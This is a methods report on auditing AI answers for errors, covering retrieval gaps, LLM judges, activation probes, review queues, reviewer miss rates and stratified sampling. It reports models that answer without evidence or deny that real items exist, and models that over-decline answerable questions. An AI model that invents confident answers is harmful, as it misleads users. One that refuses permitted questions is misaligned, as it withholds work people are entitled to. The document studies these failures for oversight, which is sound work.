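Telling a model to decline when its documents lack the answer doesn't reliably stop it from answering. *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence* (2026) tested 12 small and medium-sized models that were told to reply "unanswerable" in such cases. They still answered between 40.0% and 99.3% of 300 questions with insufficient documents. Some also wrongly declined up to 29.7% of the questions with sufficient documents.

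*DeclineCraft* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026) tested 27 models with 1,000 questions about the video game Minecraft, whose developers regularly add new items. The models could search a copy of the game's wiki from March 2025. However, 300 of the questions were about later additions, so the answers were not in the wiki or, in most cases, in the model's training data. The right response to these questions was to admit not knowing the answer.

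| Average over 40 combinations of model and setting | Admits it lacks the answer (300 unanswerable questions) | Answer accuracy (700 answerable questions) |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 17.1% | 24.3% |
| One search | 56.4% | 68.5% |
| Up to two further searches at the model's request | 46.4% | 69.3% |

Thakur and colleagues found that searching made models more willing to admit ignorance. Their figures come only from questions with no available answer, so they are better evidence of how models handle missing information than the earlier results from Joren and colleagues, which seem to contradict them. In the earlier study, Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined 84.1% of questions without documents and only 52% with them, but the documents answered some of those questions, and declining fewer of these is an improvement.

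Even after one search, models mishandled almost 44% of the unanswerable questions. Sometimes they denied that the subject of the question existed. When a player asked how much protection copper horse armor gives, Qwen3 32B replied that the game had no such item, so it would give 0 points. The item was new, and the correct answer was 4. A legal research assistant could make the same mistake by denying that a recent statute exists, and a user might easily take the denial for a careful correction.

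A gap in the search results can also make a model too cautious. *MuninAI* (2026) reports that Qwen3.6 declined 74.9% of questions when it received five search results and 22.6% when it received none. When the search missed the relevant document, the model declined because the results lacked the answer, even though it might have answered correctly without them. Whether such refusals count as errors depends on the reviewers' standard.

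#### Cases that a yes-or-no label misses

Later work has divided insufficient context into finer categories. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026) covers questions that the documents only partly answer, so a model should answer one part and decline another. *CLADE* (2026) covers documents that narrow down the answer without settling it, so a model could still name the right category.

Sufficient context can also be wrong. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) reports tests of small models on passages where the right answer had been replaced with a plausible wrong one. Instructions to decline worked well when the evidence was missing but not when it was misleading. Such a passage is sufficient by Joren and colleagues' definition, so a sufficiency test would not flag it. The outdated court rule from the previous section is the same kind of failure, which is why it needed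 its own trigger.

#### Detecting and checking a gap

A program can look for signs of a gap in the search results before anyone reads the answer. The search may have returned nothing from the right jurisdiction, or only documents with low relevance scores. If the system lets the model run more searches, its records also show when the model treated the first results as insufficient. A second model can label each set of documents as sufficient or not, but false alarms will be common if gaps are rare.

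Suppose that 1,000 of the running example's 10,000 answers have a gap and the second model labels 93% of each kind correctly. It would mark 930 answers with a gap and 630 without one, so 40% of its marks would be false alarms. Some of the 930 answers with a gap would still be correct. Combining the label with the answering model's stated confidence can help. Joren and colleagues used both to decide which answers to withhold, and this raised the share of correct answers among those given by 2% to 10%.

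The reviewer should read the question and the fetched documents before the answer, and note whether the documents settle the question, because reading a fluent answer first could make a loosely related passage look like support. If the documents don't settle it, the reviewer still has to find the missing source.

### Where triggers combine

Citations on obscure subjects combine two of the triggers. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) describes earlier research suggesting that models invent more references on subjects with little training text. Topaz and colleagues found long lists of invented co-authors, which may have a similar cause, since many texts name only the first author of a paper they cite.

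Retrieval gaps are more likely to cause errors when the input contains many similar passages. In the Minecraft tests, giving models ten passages instead of five made them less likely, on average, to decline to answer when they lacked the information. Adding two common search improvements, query rewriting and re-ranking, had the same effect on all 12 models tested. Thakur and colleagues don't establish why, but one of their examples suggests a reason. A model first responded that it had no information about a new creature called a Sulfur Cube. After searching further, it found a passage about Magma Cubes and based its answer on that.

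Reviewers need to measure the error rate directly where two triggers overlap, because multiplying the triggers' lifts can overstate it. In the running example, multiplying would predict an error rate of 48% for answers with two triggers whose lifts are 4 and 3. But if the search fails because a name is rare, both triggers mark the same failure, and the rate among answers with both may be no higher than 16%.

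### Which triggers have weakened

Some models now guess less often when they don't know a fact. In November 2025, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025) reported that all but three of the models tested were more likely to give a wrong answer than a right one. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that the hallucination rate had fallen from 92% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra. Those two rates come from an older set of questions, so they aren't comparable with the November figures for Gemini. The contrast between Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.1 shows that a recently released model doesn't necessarily have a low rate.

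In Topaz and colleagues' test, models released in 2026 invented fewer references than older ones. Their more recent training data may explain some of the improvement. Even so, published papers contain more invented references than before, probably because more researchers now use language models.

The evidence of improvement is weakest for retrieval gaps. Among the 27 models Thakur and colleagues tested, newer models did not decline to answer unanswerable questions significantly more often than older ones, nor did larger models among the 20 open ones. Special training did increase how often models declined. One small model trained to decline did so on 89.3% of the unanswerable questions, compared with 35.7% for its base model, but it attempted only 43.6% of the answerable ones.

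A trigger can remain useful after the errors it flags become less common. If a new model halves both the error rate among marked answers, from 16% to 8%, and the base rate, from 4% to 2%, the lift is still 4. The targeted audit and the random spot-check would each find half as many errors per hour as before, so the targeted audit would still find 2.4 times as many as the spot-check. If the new model fixes only the mechanism that causes errors in the marked answers, the lift falls, and reviewers may need a different trigger.

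## Ordering the review queue and choosing the check

A good trigger usually marks more answers than reviewers can read. In the running example it marks 1,500, and reviewers have time for 600. They have to decide which ones to read first and what to do with each.

### Cheap checks on everything

Automatic checks come first, because a program can run them on every output. The table shows what each one leaves for a reader.

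| Part of the output | What a program can check | What a reader has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Citation | The document exists, and its title, authors and number match | Whether it supports the claim |
| Quotation | The quoted words appear in the document | Whether the quotation is fair in context |
| Figure | The number appears in the source | Whether it is for the right year, company and unit |
| Fetched document | No later version exists | Whether a later change affects the answer |
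| Completeness | Very little | Whether the answer leaves out something important |

As with citation lookups, a person has to confirm each failure, but this is quick because the reviewer looks at only one detail.

Suppose these programs catch 80 of the running example's 400 errors, 60 of them in marked answers, and also raise 40 false alarms. Reviewers settle all 120 alerts in 4 hours, at 2 minutes each. Setting up the trigger takes another 10 hours, which leaves time to check 573 marked answers, 12.5% of which are now wrong. Reviewers find about 72 more errors this way, for a total of 152, compared with 96 from the targeted audit alone.

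The automatic checks also change how useful the trigger is. Here they lower the error rate among marked answers from 16% to 12.5%. If nearly all the errors in a trigger's marked answers were invented citations, the trigger might have no lift after the lookup. Reviewers should therefore measure lift on outputs that have passed the automatic checks.

### Ranking by trigger

Reviewers with several triggers can rank them by expected yield. The figures below are invented.

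| Trigger | Error rate | Minutes per check | Errors per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rarely mentioned name | 10% | 4 | 1.5 |
| Later version of the fetched document exists | 20% | 10 | 1.2 |
| No document from the right jurisdiction | 30% | 30 | 0.6 |
| None | 1.9% | 6 | 0.19 |

Answers with no document from the right jurisdiction are the most likely to be wrong, but they have the lowest yield of the three marked groups because reviewers have to find the missing law themselves.

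A trigger gives every answer in its group the same priority. To rank answers within a group, an organisation needs a score for each one.

### A second model as judge

One source of scores is a second language model acting as a *judge*. It reads the question, the sources and the answer, and replies YES or NO to whether the answer is right. A program can record how probable each reply was, instead of the reply itself:

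score = P(YES) / (P(YES) + P(NO))

Reviewers start with the lowest scores. Bare replies would leave thousands of answers tied.

Judges vary widely in how many errors they catch. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to leading models and two commercial reviewing tools. The best system caught 71 and the worst caught 30, but together they caught 93. Combining judges therefore looks worthwhile, though it also adds false alarms, which Litvak didn't count.

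All seven errors that no system caught were omissions. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, found the same weakness in medical notes. Eight types of judge compared pairs of notes that were identical except for one error. On a scale where 0.5 is chance, the judges scored 0.79 to 0.94 at picking out the flawed note when the error was added or altered text, but only 0.50 to 0.63 when it was a missing fact.

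Rewording the instructions didn't solve the problem. Having the model list the facts in the consultation and then look for each one in the note helped, but the more sensitive of two such methods still flagged only 36.9% of the notes with an omission, along with 6.2% of the complete ones. If 100 of 1,000 notes had an omission, it would flag about 93 notes, 37 of them correctly. In an earlier study cited by Fox and colleagues, physicians caught omissions about as often as other errors, so looking for missing material is a good use of a reader's time.

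A judge can also be right about most of what it flags and still miss many mistakes. In *To Err Is Human* (2025), people confirmed 263 of the 316 possible mistakes that an AI checker flagged in published papers, but the checker found only 60% of 90 planted mistakes. Giving a judge more to read may not help. *Beyond Accuracy: How Procedural Traces Shift the Decision Criterion of LLM Overseers* (2026) reports that elaborate records of how work was done made some judges reject correct work.

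### Probes that read a model's internal states

As a language model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. A *probe* is a small program that learns to predict from these numbers whether an answer is correct, using answers that someone has marked right or wrong.

Gulati and Wunder (2026), in *Auditing the Judge*, compared probes with judges on two sets of mathematics problems, GSM8K and the harder MATH. Three small open models solved the problems and then judged their own answers. The probe read the activations just before the model gave its verdict. Each method then picked the 5% of answers that looked most likely to be wrong, so the budget was measured in answers rather than hours.

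| Model and problems | Base rate | Recall, judge | Recall, probe | Highest possible recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B, GSM8K | 6.1% | 26.3% | 48.7% | about 82% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, GSM8K | 8.1% | 30.8% | 40.2% | about 62% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, GSM8K | 17.8% | 12.0% | 22.7% | about 28% |
| Gemma 3 12B, MATH | 18.4% | 20.0% | 25.4% | about 27% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, MATH | 27.0% | 15.7% | 17.0% | about 19% |
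| Llama 3.1 8B, MATH | 49.4% | 8.0% | 10.1% | about 10% |

A random 5% would have a recall of 5% in every row. The probe had higher recall than the judge in all six settings, by 1.3 to 22.5 percentage points. The gains on MATH look small partly because there were so many errors that 5% of the answers could contain only a fraction of them. Nearly every answer the probe picked for Llama on MATH was wrong.

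The advantage was less clear with larger budgets. At 10%, the probe was ahead in all six settings, but in two of them the difference could have been due to chance. At 20%, there was no clear difference for Gemma or Qwen on GSM8K.

An organisation should compare rankings at its own review budget. A common summary measure is the chance that a random right answer scores higher than a random wrong one. Gulati and Wunder prove that this measure averages recall over every possible budget, including impractically large ones. On GSM8K, Qwen's judge scored slightly higher than the probe on this measure, 0.873 to 0.858, even though the probe found more errors at a 5% budget.

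They also give a formula for the error rate among the answers that nobody reviews:

remaining error rate = base rate × (1 − recall) / (1 − share reviewed)

In the running example, the targeted audit covers 6% of the answers and finds 24% of the errors. The remaining answers still have an error rate of about 3.2%, compared with 4% for the full set.

To use a probe, an organisation must run the model itself, because outside providers don't normally expose activations. Gulati and Wunder's probes also needed thousands of marked answers from the same model and kind of problem, whereas the judge needed none. When Gulati and Wunder trained a probe on one set of problems and used it on the other, the judge ranked answers better than the probe in five of six cases. Some technical settings changed along with the problems, so the new subject may not be the only reason the probes did worse.

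Wang (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, found a similar pattern with numerical questions about company filings. When only 20% of the answers could be checked, using a probe to select them caught 45% of Qwen3-8B's errors, while using the model's own assessment of its answers caught 37%. For Llama 3.1 8B, the probe did no better than a combination of signals that are easier to obtain. Probes helped most with answers that a model repeated in all eight further attempts. On the main set of questions, 15% to 23% of these repeated answers were wrong.

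Both studies used small models and questions with a short, definite answer, so neither shows that a probe could rank legal memos. An organisation can test any score as it would test a trigger, by checking a sample of high-scoring and low-scoring outputs.

### Risk, repairability, impact and cost

Triggers, judges and probes all estimate the chance that an answer is wrong. *Risk Is Not Review Value* proposes a score that also takes account of what a review would achieve:

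review value = risk × repairability × impact / cost

*Repairability* runs from 0 to 1. It is the product of two ratings, one for whether the evidence shows what needs changing and one for whether there is a single clear correction. *Impact* is how serious the error would be, and *cost* is the effort of the review.

An answer with a 60% risk, a repairability of 0.1 and an impact of 2 that takes 10 minutes to check has a review value of 0.012. Another answer with a risk of only 30%, a repairability of 1 and an impact of 1 that takes 5 minutes to check has a value of 0.06, so reviewers would check it first.

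The researchers tested the score on 720 answers about financial tables and scientific claims, half of them wrong. The review budget was 20%, or 144 answers, so at least 60% of the 360 wrong answers went unreviewed. They also counted the wrong answers still exposed after repair, meaning those that nobody had reviewed or that the test's rules gave no definite way to correct.

| Order of review | Wrong answers left unreviewed | Wrong answers still exposed after repair |
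|---|---|---|
| Random | 80.0% | 91.1% |
| By risk | 60.5% | 88.1% |
| By review value | 60.0% | 71.6% |
| Lowest possible | 60.0% | 60.0% |

Ranking by risk and ranking by value caught almost the same number of wrong answers, but value ranking caught about 102 that could be repaired, compared with about 43 for risk ranking. The gap was smaller when errors were rarer. With 5% of the answers wrong, 55.1% of the wrong answers were still exposed under value ranking and 63.2% under risk ranking.

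The gain came at the expense of errors that are hard to repair, as the results by type of error show.

| Type of error | Repairability | Impact | Left unreviewed by value ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong number | 1.00 | 1 | 6.7% |
| Reversed direction, such as a rise for a fall | 0.81 | 1 | 50.0% |
| Unsupported addition | 0.42 | 2 | 78.3% |
| Wrong conclusion | 0.20 | 3 | 62.5% |
| Distorted scope | 0.09 | 2 | 100% |

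Every distortion of scope went unreviewed. In legal research, that could mean never checking an answer that applies a rule for large employers to all employers. Value ranking left 66.8% of the wrong answers' total impact unreviewed, while risk ranking left 54.9%.

The test also differs from a real audit in several ways. The researchers constructed the errors, chose the repairability and impact ratings themselves, and assumed every answer took the same effort to review. They did not time any reviewers. When they raised both of the ratings used to calculate repairability by 0.2, value ranking did slightly worse than risk ranking.

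The idea is still useful if "repair" includes withdrawing an answer. A reviewer who can see that an answer overstates a rule can stop people from relying on it, even without knowing the right wording. An organisation should also set aside some review time for serious errors that the score ranks at the bottom of the queue.

### How long to spend on each answer

Checking work can take a large fraction of the time needed to do it. *Counting the Bandages* cites figures from GDPval, OpenAI's test of professional tasks, in which experts needed 404 minutes to do a task and 109 minutes to review a version of it. Whether a trigger breaks even also depends on review time, so reviewers should record it for each type of check.

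The same paper treats checking as a search. If finding an error takes κ minutes on average, the chance of finding it within V minutes is:

1 − e^(−V/κ)

Each extra minute therefore adds less than the one before. If opening an answer and its sources takes 4 minutes and κ is 5, reviewers find the most errors per hour by searching each answer for about 5 minutes, or 9 minutes in all. They then find almost two-thirds of the errors in the answers they read. This limit applies only when the aim is to find as many errors as possible, and a document going to court still needs a full check.

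Reviewers need to spend their time on a check that can expose the suspected error. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people supervised an AI agent on programming tasks. They often missed hidden defects while feeling highly confident, partly because they ran generic checks. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) tested a display that set out a task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster and felt more confident, but their accuracy didn't meaningfully change. Reviewers' confidence is therefore a poor measure of how well a check works. Each trigger needs its own instructions, such as "compare the date of the fetched rule with the current version".

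### When errors are rare

People miss more of what they are looking for when it seldom appears. In *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 100 mammograms, half of which showed cancer, to the normal work of 14 radiologists over nine months. Only about 1% of all the cases the radiologists read showed cancer, and they missed 30% of the added cancers. Six of them later read the same 100 cases in a single session, where half the cases showed cancer, and missed 12%. The later session was openly an experiment, so rarity may not explain the whole difference.

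*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications on visual search. When targets were rare, people became less willing to report one, but their ability to tell targets from other items didn't reliably change. Feedback after every item strengthened the effect, probably because it kept confirming that no target was there.

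These results support the earlier suspicion that reviewers recognise fewer errors in a random spot-check than among marked answers. But the results come from images, not text, and most compare targets that appear about 2% to 5% of the time with targets that appear about half the time. The difference between 4% and 16% in the running example is much smaller, so its effect is probably smaller too.

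Reviewers who are told where to look can also see errors that aren't there. Caruso and colleagues describe a mammography experiment in which exaggerated feedback about missed cancers led people to report too many cancers. In other experiments, people who received no feedback broadened a category as real examples of it became rarer. Reviewers might likewise start counting trivial flaws as errors as a system improves. A written standard with worked examples makes this shift easier to notice.

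### Planted errors

One remedy is to add known errors to the queue. Airport security systems do this by projecting images of weapons into X-rays of real bags and notifying the screener immediately afterwards that the weapon was not real.

In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), students looked for a T among Ls on a screen, with a T present 10% of the time. When 50 screens with a planted T and feedback were added to 250 ordinary screens, the students found more of the ordinary Ts without more false alarms. But when they looked for both T and O and the planted screens contained only one of the letters, they got no better at finding the other. Planted errors should therefore cover every kind of error that matters, including omissions.

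Some of the evidence is unfavorable. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempted remedies. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, and they also increased false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planted cases improved detection no more than having two people screen each case.

Planted errors also use up reviewing time. Raising the error rate in a random spot-check of 1,000 answers from 4% to 10% would mean replacing about 63 of them with planted errors. The remaining 937 real answers would contain about 37.5 errors, compared with 40 in the original 1,000. Reviewers who normally recognise 70% of errors would have to recognise about 75% to find as many real errors as before. Someone must also keep the planted answers from reaching users.

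### Mixing flagged and unflagged answers

The other remedy is to shuffle some unflagged answers in with the flagged ones and hide the flags and scores. Reviewers then can't reject an answer just because a program marked it, or skim one because its score looked good.

The closest evidence comes from an experiment in *Counting the Bandages*, in which an AI reviewer checked drafts with planted errors. Of these drafts, 30% contained a wrong figure. When the reviewer was told that only 3% did, it looked up about seven fewer of the nine figures in each draft, and wrong figures got through in 22.5% of the drafts, compared with none when it knew the true rate. Telling it to treat the 3% as unverified didn't help. The paper also cites work on AI code review in which removing misleading labels restored detection, but warning about them did not. People may react differently, but hiding a score takes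 almost no effort.

Checking unflagged answers leaves less time for flagged ones. If reviewers in the running example check 480 flagged and 120 unflagged answers at 9 minutes each, they find about 79 errors, instead of the 96 they would find by checking only flagged answers. The error rate in the mixed queue is still about 13%, so errors don't become much rarer. Reviewers can also keep the benefit of a focused check by applying the trigger's instructions to every answer in the queue.

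Reading unflagged answers also protects against a weak flagging system. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated reviews of payments in SNAP, the US food assistance program, using assumed error-detection rates. When people reviewed only flagged cases, lowering the share of detectable errors that the AI flagged from 100% to 60% reduced the number of jurisdictions that met their target from 21 to 17. When people also reviewed unflagged cases, the number fell only from 27 to 25.

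## Keeping a random sample to measure errors and find what targeting misses

Reviewers who mix unflagged answers into the queue can also use them to estimate the system's overall error rate, provided they draw the answers at random and record each one's chance of selection. Checking these answers can reveal errors that no trigger flags.

### What a random sample proves

If reviewers check n random answers and find no errors, the true error rate could still be above zero. If that rate is p, the chance that all n answers are correct is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. Reviewers can therefore be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 3/n, a result known as the *rule of three*.

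After 300 answers without an error, the upper limit on the error rate is 1%, so a month of 10,000 answers could still include 100 wrong ones. To lower the limit to 0.1%, reviewers would have to check 3,000 answers without finding an error, which would take 300 hours at 6 minutes each. The rule holds only if reviewers recognise every error they read. If they recognise only 60%, the limit after 300 answers is about 1.7%.

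When the sample does contain errors, the 95% margin is roughly:

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

For an error rate of 4% and a sample of 1,000, the margin of error is 1.2 percentage points. Halving the margin takes about four times as many checks. The total number of answers hardly matters unless the sample is a large part of it. In the running example, the sample is a tenth of the month's 10,000 answers, which reduces the margin slightly. The sample contains 40 errors, which gives an estimate of 400 for the month, plus or minus about 115.

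### Weighting each error by its chance of selection

A purely targeted audit can't estimate the overall error rate. If reviewers check 600 of the 1,500 marked answers and find 96 wrong, they can estimate that about 240 of the marked answers are wrong. But they have read none of the other 8,500 answers, so the overall error rate could be anywhere from about 2.4% to 87.4%.

The solution is to give every answer some chance of selection. An answer's *inclusion probability* is the chance that reviewers will select it, and each error they find counts as 1 divided by that probability:

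estimated errors = sum of 1/π over all the errors found

Here π is the inclusion probability of the answer with the error. Statisticians call this the *Horvitz-Thompson estimate*.

In the running example, suppose reviewers spend 10 hours setting up the trigger, 60 hours on marked answers and 30 hours on unmarked ones. The marked and unmarked answers are each a *stratum*, a group that reviewers define before sampling and sample separately.

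| | Marked answers | Unmarked answers |
|---|---|---|
| Answers in the month | 1,500 | 8,500 |
| Answers checked | 400 | 300 |
| Inclusion probability | 26.7% | 3.5% |
| Errors found | 64 | 6 |
| Weight of each error found | 3.75 | 28.3 |
| Estimated errors | 240 | 170 |

The estimated total is 410, close to the true figure of 400. Without the weights, reviewers would see 70 errors in 700 answers and conclude that 10% of all answers were wrong.

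To find the margin, reviewers calculate the following for each stratum, where N is its size, n the number of answers checked and p the error rate found:

N² × (1 − n/N) × p(1 − p) / n

They add the two results, take the square root and multiply by 1.96, which gives a margin of about 140. Almost nine-tenths of the uncertainty comes from the unmarked answers, where finding one more error would have raised the estimate by 28. The margin is rough because it depends on only six errors. Wilson's method, which handles small counts better, gives a range of about 80 to 365 errors among the unmarked answers.

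The estimate is right on average even if the trigger is useless, though a poor trigger makes it less precise. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* that the estimate is unbiased for any choice of strata and any division of checks between them, as long as reviewers draw at random within each stratum and check at least one item in each.

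Reading a ranked queue from the top breaks the rule about random draws. If reviewers read the 400 most suspicious of the marked answers, those answers will contain more errors than the other 1,100, and a weight of 3.75 will be too high. Reviewers can instead treat the top 400 as a separate stratum and draw a random sample from the other 1,100. Every answer in the top 400 then has an inclusion probability of 1, so each error there counts once.

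### Dividing the hours between finding and measuring

Moving hours from marked to unmarked answers changes both the number of errors found and the precision of the estimate. The table assumes error rates of 16% and 2%, as in the sample above. Each row except the last includes 10 hours of set-up.

| Hours on marked / unmarked answers | Errors found | Margin for the month's total |
|---|---|---|
| 90 / 0 | 96 | No estimate |
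| 60 / 30 | 70 | ±140 |
| 45 / 45 | 57 | ±121 |
| 33 / 57 | 47 | ±116 |
| 19 / 71 (in proportion to stratum size) | 34 | ±124 |
| Random spot-check, no trigger | 40 | ±115 |

The 60/30 split finds 30 more errors than a random spot-check, but its margin of error is about 25 wider. It finds 26 fewer errors than a purely targeted audit but also produces an estimate. An organisation that mainly wants to correct answers might accept a margin of 140, but one that must show a regulator that the error rate is below 5% would need a much smaller one.

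The 33/57 split gives the smallest margin of any split. It follows from *Neyman allocation*, a rule that assigns more checks to strata that are large or whose results vary more. When checks take different amounts of time, the number of checks in each stratum should be proportional to:

N × √(p(1 − p)) / √t

Here t is the time per check. The result is about 183 for marked answers and 486 for unmarked ones, so reviewers should check about 2.7 unmarked answers for every marked one. Marked answers vary more, but there are far fewer of them.

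Even this split is no more precise than the random spot-check, because set-up and slower checks use up the gain. In a later month without set-up, the best split would have a margin of about 109.

### Neyman allocation on language models

Reviewers don't know the error rates before they start, so they have to guess how much each stratum varies. Liu, Liu and colleagues have a smaller, cheaper model answer each question ten times. They sort the questions into five strata by how much the answers disagree, then assign more checks to those with more disagreement. In four comparisons, this matched the precision of a random sample with 15% to 28% fewer labels (answers that a person has marked right or wrong). With GPT-5.4 nano as the smaller model and GPT-5.4 as the model under test, 22 labels gave the same precision as 30 from a random sample.

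The same idea can also make an estimate worse. *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 19 systems that answer questions and cite evidence. People had already judged whether the evidence supported each of 1,000 answers per system, so the researchers could make an estimate from 250 of those judgments at a time and compare it with the result from all 1,000. They sorted the answers into ten strata by an automatic checker's score and used the scores to predict which strata would vary most.

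The predicted allocation reduced the squared error for 13 of the 19 systems, by up to 49.5%, compared with sampling each stratum in proportion to its size. But it increased the error for one system by 71.7%. The automatic checker gave the answers in the top stratum a very high probability of being supported, so the allocation cut human checks there from 25 to 5, although people had judged only 77% of those answers to be supported.

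Liu, Liu and colleagues' method is less exposed to this danger because it adds a constant to every stratum's predicted variation. With the constant they chose, no question is more than about 1.7 times as likely to be checked as any other, apart from rounding. Both studies counted labels rather than hours, and Liu, Liu and colleagues used only questions with definite answers.

Liu, Zou and colleagues recommend starting with proportional sampling within strata. In *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026), Choi, Kuai and colleagues also found that it worked well. They grouped GPT-5.5's answers to 8,000 multiple-choice questions by the model's stated confidence, then simulated audits of 200 answers. The model's accuracy was 80.5%.

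| How the 200 checks were divided | Typical error of the estimate |
|---|---|
| Equally between strata | 4.56 points |
| In proportion to stratum size | 2.46 points |
| By Neyman allocation, using the true variation | 2.41 points |

By the usual formula, a plain random sample of 200 would be off by about 2.8 points. Dividing the checks equally among the strata was worse than not stratifying, because it put too many checks on rare confidence levels. The model's confidence was poorly calibrated, but this didn't bias the estimate.

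Reviewers could also learn the best allocation during the audit. *TS-Neyman* (2026) describes a method that favours strata where more checks seem likely to improve the estimate, while continuing to check those whose variation is uncertain. However, using early results to choose where to check next can distort the final estimate. When Liu, Zou and colleagues set the allocation from a first batch of labels and then pooled all the labels, their 95% intervals contained the true value only 88% to 94% of the time. An organisation that audits every month can avoid this problem by setting each month's allocation from the previous month's results.

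Some methods of choosing informative items have a more persistent bias. *Fault-Tolerant Evaluation for Sample-Efficient Model Performance Estimators* (Zhu, Wu and Xu, 2026) examined one that estimated a text classifier's accuracy. With 60 to 100 labels, its estimates were too high on average. The usual measure of error hardly changed, because the estimates also became more consistent with each other. Averaging several months of such estimates wouldn't remove the bias.

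### Measuring with a second model

A language model that judges every answer might seem to make the random sample unnecessary, but people still have to measure the judge's mistakes. Suppose the judge accepts a share s of the right answers and a share a of the wrong ones. If it accepts a share q of all answers, the true accuracy is:

(q − a) / (s − a)

If a judge accepts 95% of right answers, 40% of wrong ones and 90% of all answers, then about 91% of the answers are right. The closer the first two rates are to each other, the more any uncertainty about them affects this estimate.

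Choi and colleagues tested 56 pairs of models, with one model judging the other's answers. Only six pairs needed fewer human labels than a plain random sample would need for the same precision, even under favorable assumptions. When Claude Sonnet 5 judged GPT-5.5, 84% of its verdicts were right, but measuring its mistakes would take about four times as many labels as checking GPT-5.5 directly. On questions with images, none of the 56 pairs saved any labels.

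### Sampling the discarded documents in litigation

Lawyers use random samples to find what a document search missed. After the search, reviewers randomly sample the documents they don't plan to hand over, known as the *discard set* or *null set*. The *elusion rate* is the share of that sample that is relevant. Relevant documents in the discard set correspond to errors among unmarked answers.

A low elusion rate doesn't guarantee high recall. *There Is No One Size Fits All Sample Size Appropriate for TAR*, published by ACEDS, an association of e-discovery specialists, gives an example in which reviewers find five relevant documents in a sample of 383 from a discard set of 100,000. The set probably contains between 400 and 3,000 relevant documents. If the search has found 30,000 relevant documents, its recall is between 91% and 99%, but if it has found only 4,000, its recall could be anywhere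 from 57% to 91%.

#### How many documents a recall test needs

Dimm (2017), in *Confirming Recall Adequacy With Unbiased Multi-Stage Acceptance Testing*, calculates that reviewers need about 400 randomly chosen relevant documents to estimate recall directly to within 5 percentage points. If a share ρ of all documents is relevant, they have to read about 400/ρ documents to find that many, or 40,000 when 1% are relevant.

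An *accept-on-zero test* is much cheaper. Reviewers sample the discard set and approve the search only if they find no relevant documents. Suppose the lowest acceptable recall is 70%. At that recall, and when relevant documents are rare, about 0.3ρ of the discard set is relevant. To limit the chance of approving a worse search to 2.5%, reviewers need a sample of n documents such that:

(1 − 0.3ρ)ⁿ = 0.025

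This gives about 12/ρ, or roughly 1,200 documents when 1% are relevant. The drawback is that good searches often fail, because even a search with 90% recall leaves some relevant documents behind. Dimm's formula gives these chances of passing:

| Actual recall | Chance of passing |
|---|---|
| 70% | 2.5% |
| 80% | 9% |
| 90% | 29% |
| 95% | 54% |

A search needs recall above about 94% to be more likely to pass than fail. Reviewers can't repeat a failed test until it passes, because each attempt gives a bad search another chance to pass. The result can also depend on one borderline document, which reviewers may be inclined to dismiss after reading hundreds of irrelevant ones.

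Dimm's alternative samples from all the documents and proceeds in stages. To test for a recall of about 75%, reviewers first sample until they find 25 relevant documents. They approve the search if it had found at least 24 of them, reject it if it had found 14 or fewer, and otherwise continue to 50 relevant documents, then 100, 200 and finally 400. Dimm set the limits at each stage so that the risk of a wrong decision is at most 2.5% when recall is below 70% or above 80%. If recall is 90%, reviewers need to find about 50 relevant documents on average instead of 400.

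A zero-error rule for AI output has the same weakness. If an organisation accepts an error rate of up to 1% but requires a random sample of 300 answers to contain no errors, a system with an error rate of 0.5% will fail the test 78% of the time.

Recall also can't be estimated precisely in the running example. At a base rate of 4%, Dimm's rule requires a sample of 10,000 answers, the whole month's output. The weighted estimate gives a rougher figure. Reviewers have found 70 of about 410 errors, so their recall is about 17%, or between roughly 13% and 26% given the margin of 140 on the total.

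#### The Deal Genius sample

A patent case between Deal Genius and O2COOL shows how a random sample and a targeted search can appear to conflict. The court had put Philip Favro in charge of a dispute about emails, and his *Order Addressing the Parties' Dispute re Elusion Testing and Additional Search Terms* (2023) reports that Deal Genius had drawn a random sample of 2,397 documents from a discard set of 590,706 and found two relevant ones, an elusion rate of 0.08%.

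O2COOL then asked for one more keyword search of the discard set, using two people's names. It returned 28 documents, all relevant and none in the sample. O2COOL proposed a broader version of the search, which returned another 18 documents, or 50 counting attachments and related emails. Deal Genius refused to review them, partly because it saw no link between the search and the two documents in the sample. Favro ruled that no link was needed and ordered the review.

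Favro also thought that the 28 documents raised doubts about the sample's reliability, but a random sample of that size had about an 89% chance of missing all 28. The two relevant documents in the sample suggested that about 490 remained, with a 95% interval of roughly 60 to 1,800, so finding 28 more was no surprise. It took a targeted search to find some of the remaining documents. The ruling is still sound because, as Favro also said, reading 50 documents is a small burden.

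### Audits that choose cases as they go

Reviewers often decide what to check next after seeing the latest results, and stop when they think they have enough evidence. Ordinary statistical tests don't allow this, because someone who keeps looking at the results will eventually see a false alarm. Zhou and colleagues designed a test that remains valid however the auditor chooses cases and whenever the auditor stops. It weighs two hypotheses:

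- The *model's hypothesis* is that the system has no weak spot. Every group that makes up at least a certain share of the inputs, 5% in their experiments, meets a chosen standard of accuracy.
- The *auditor's hypothesis* is that this auditor's way of choosing cases will lead to a weak spot within a set number of checks.

The system has a weak spot if the evidence rules out the model's hypothesis, and it has passed this particular audit if the evidence rules out the auditor's.

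#### Testing by betting

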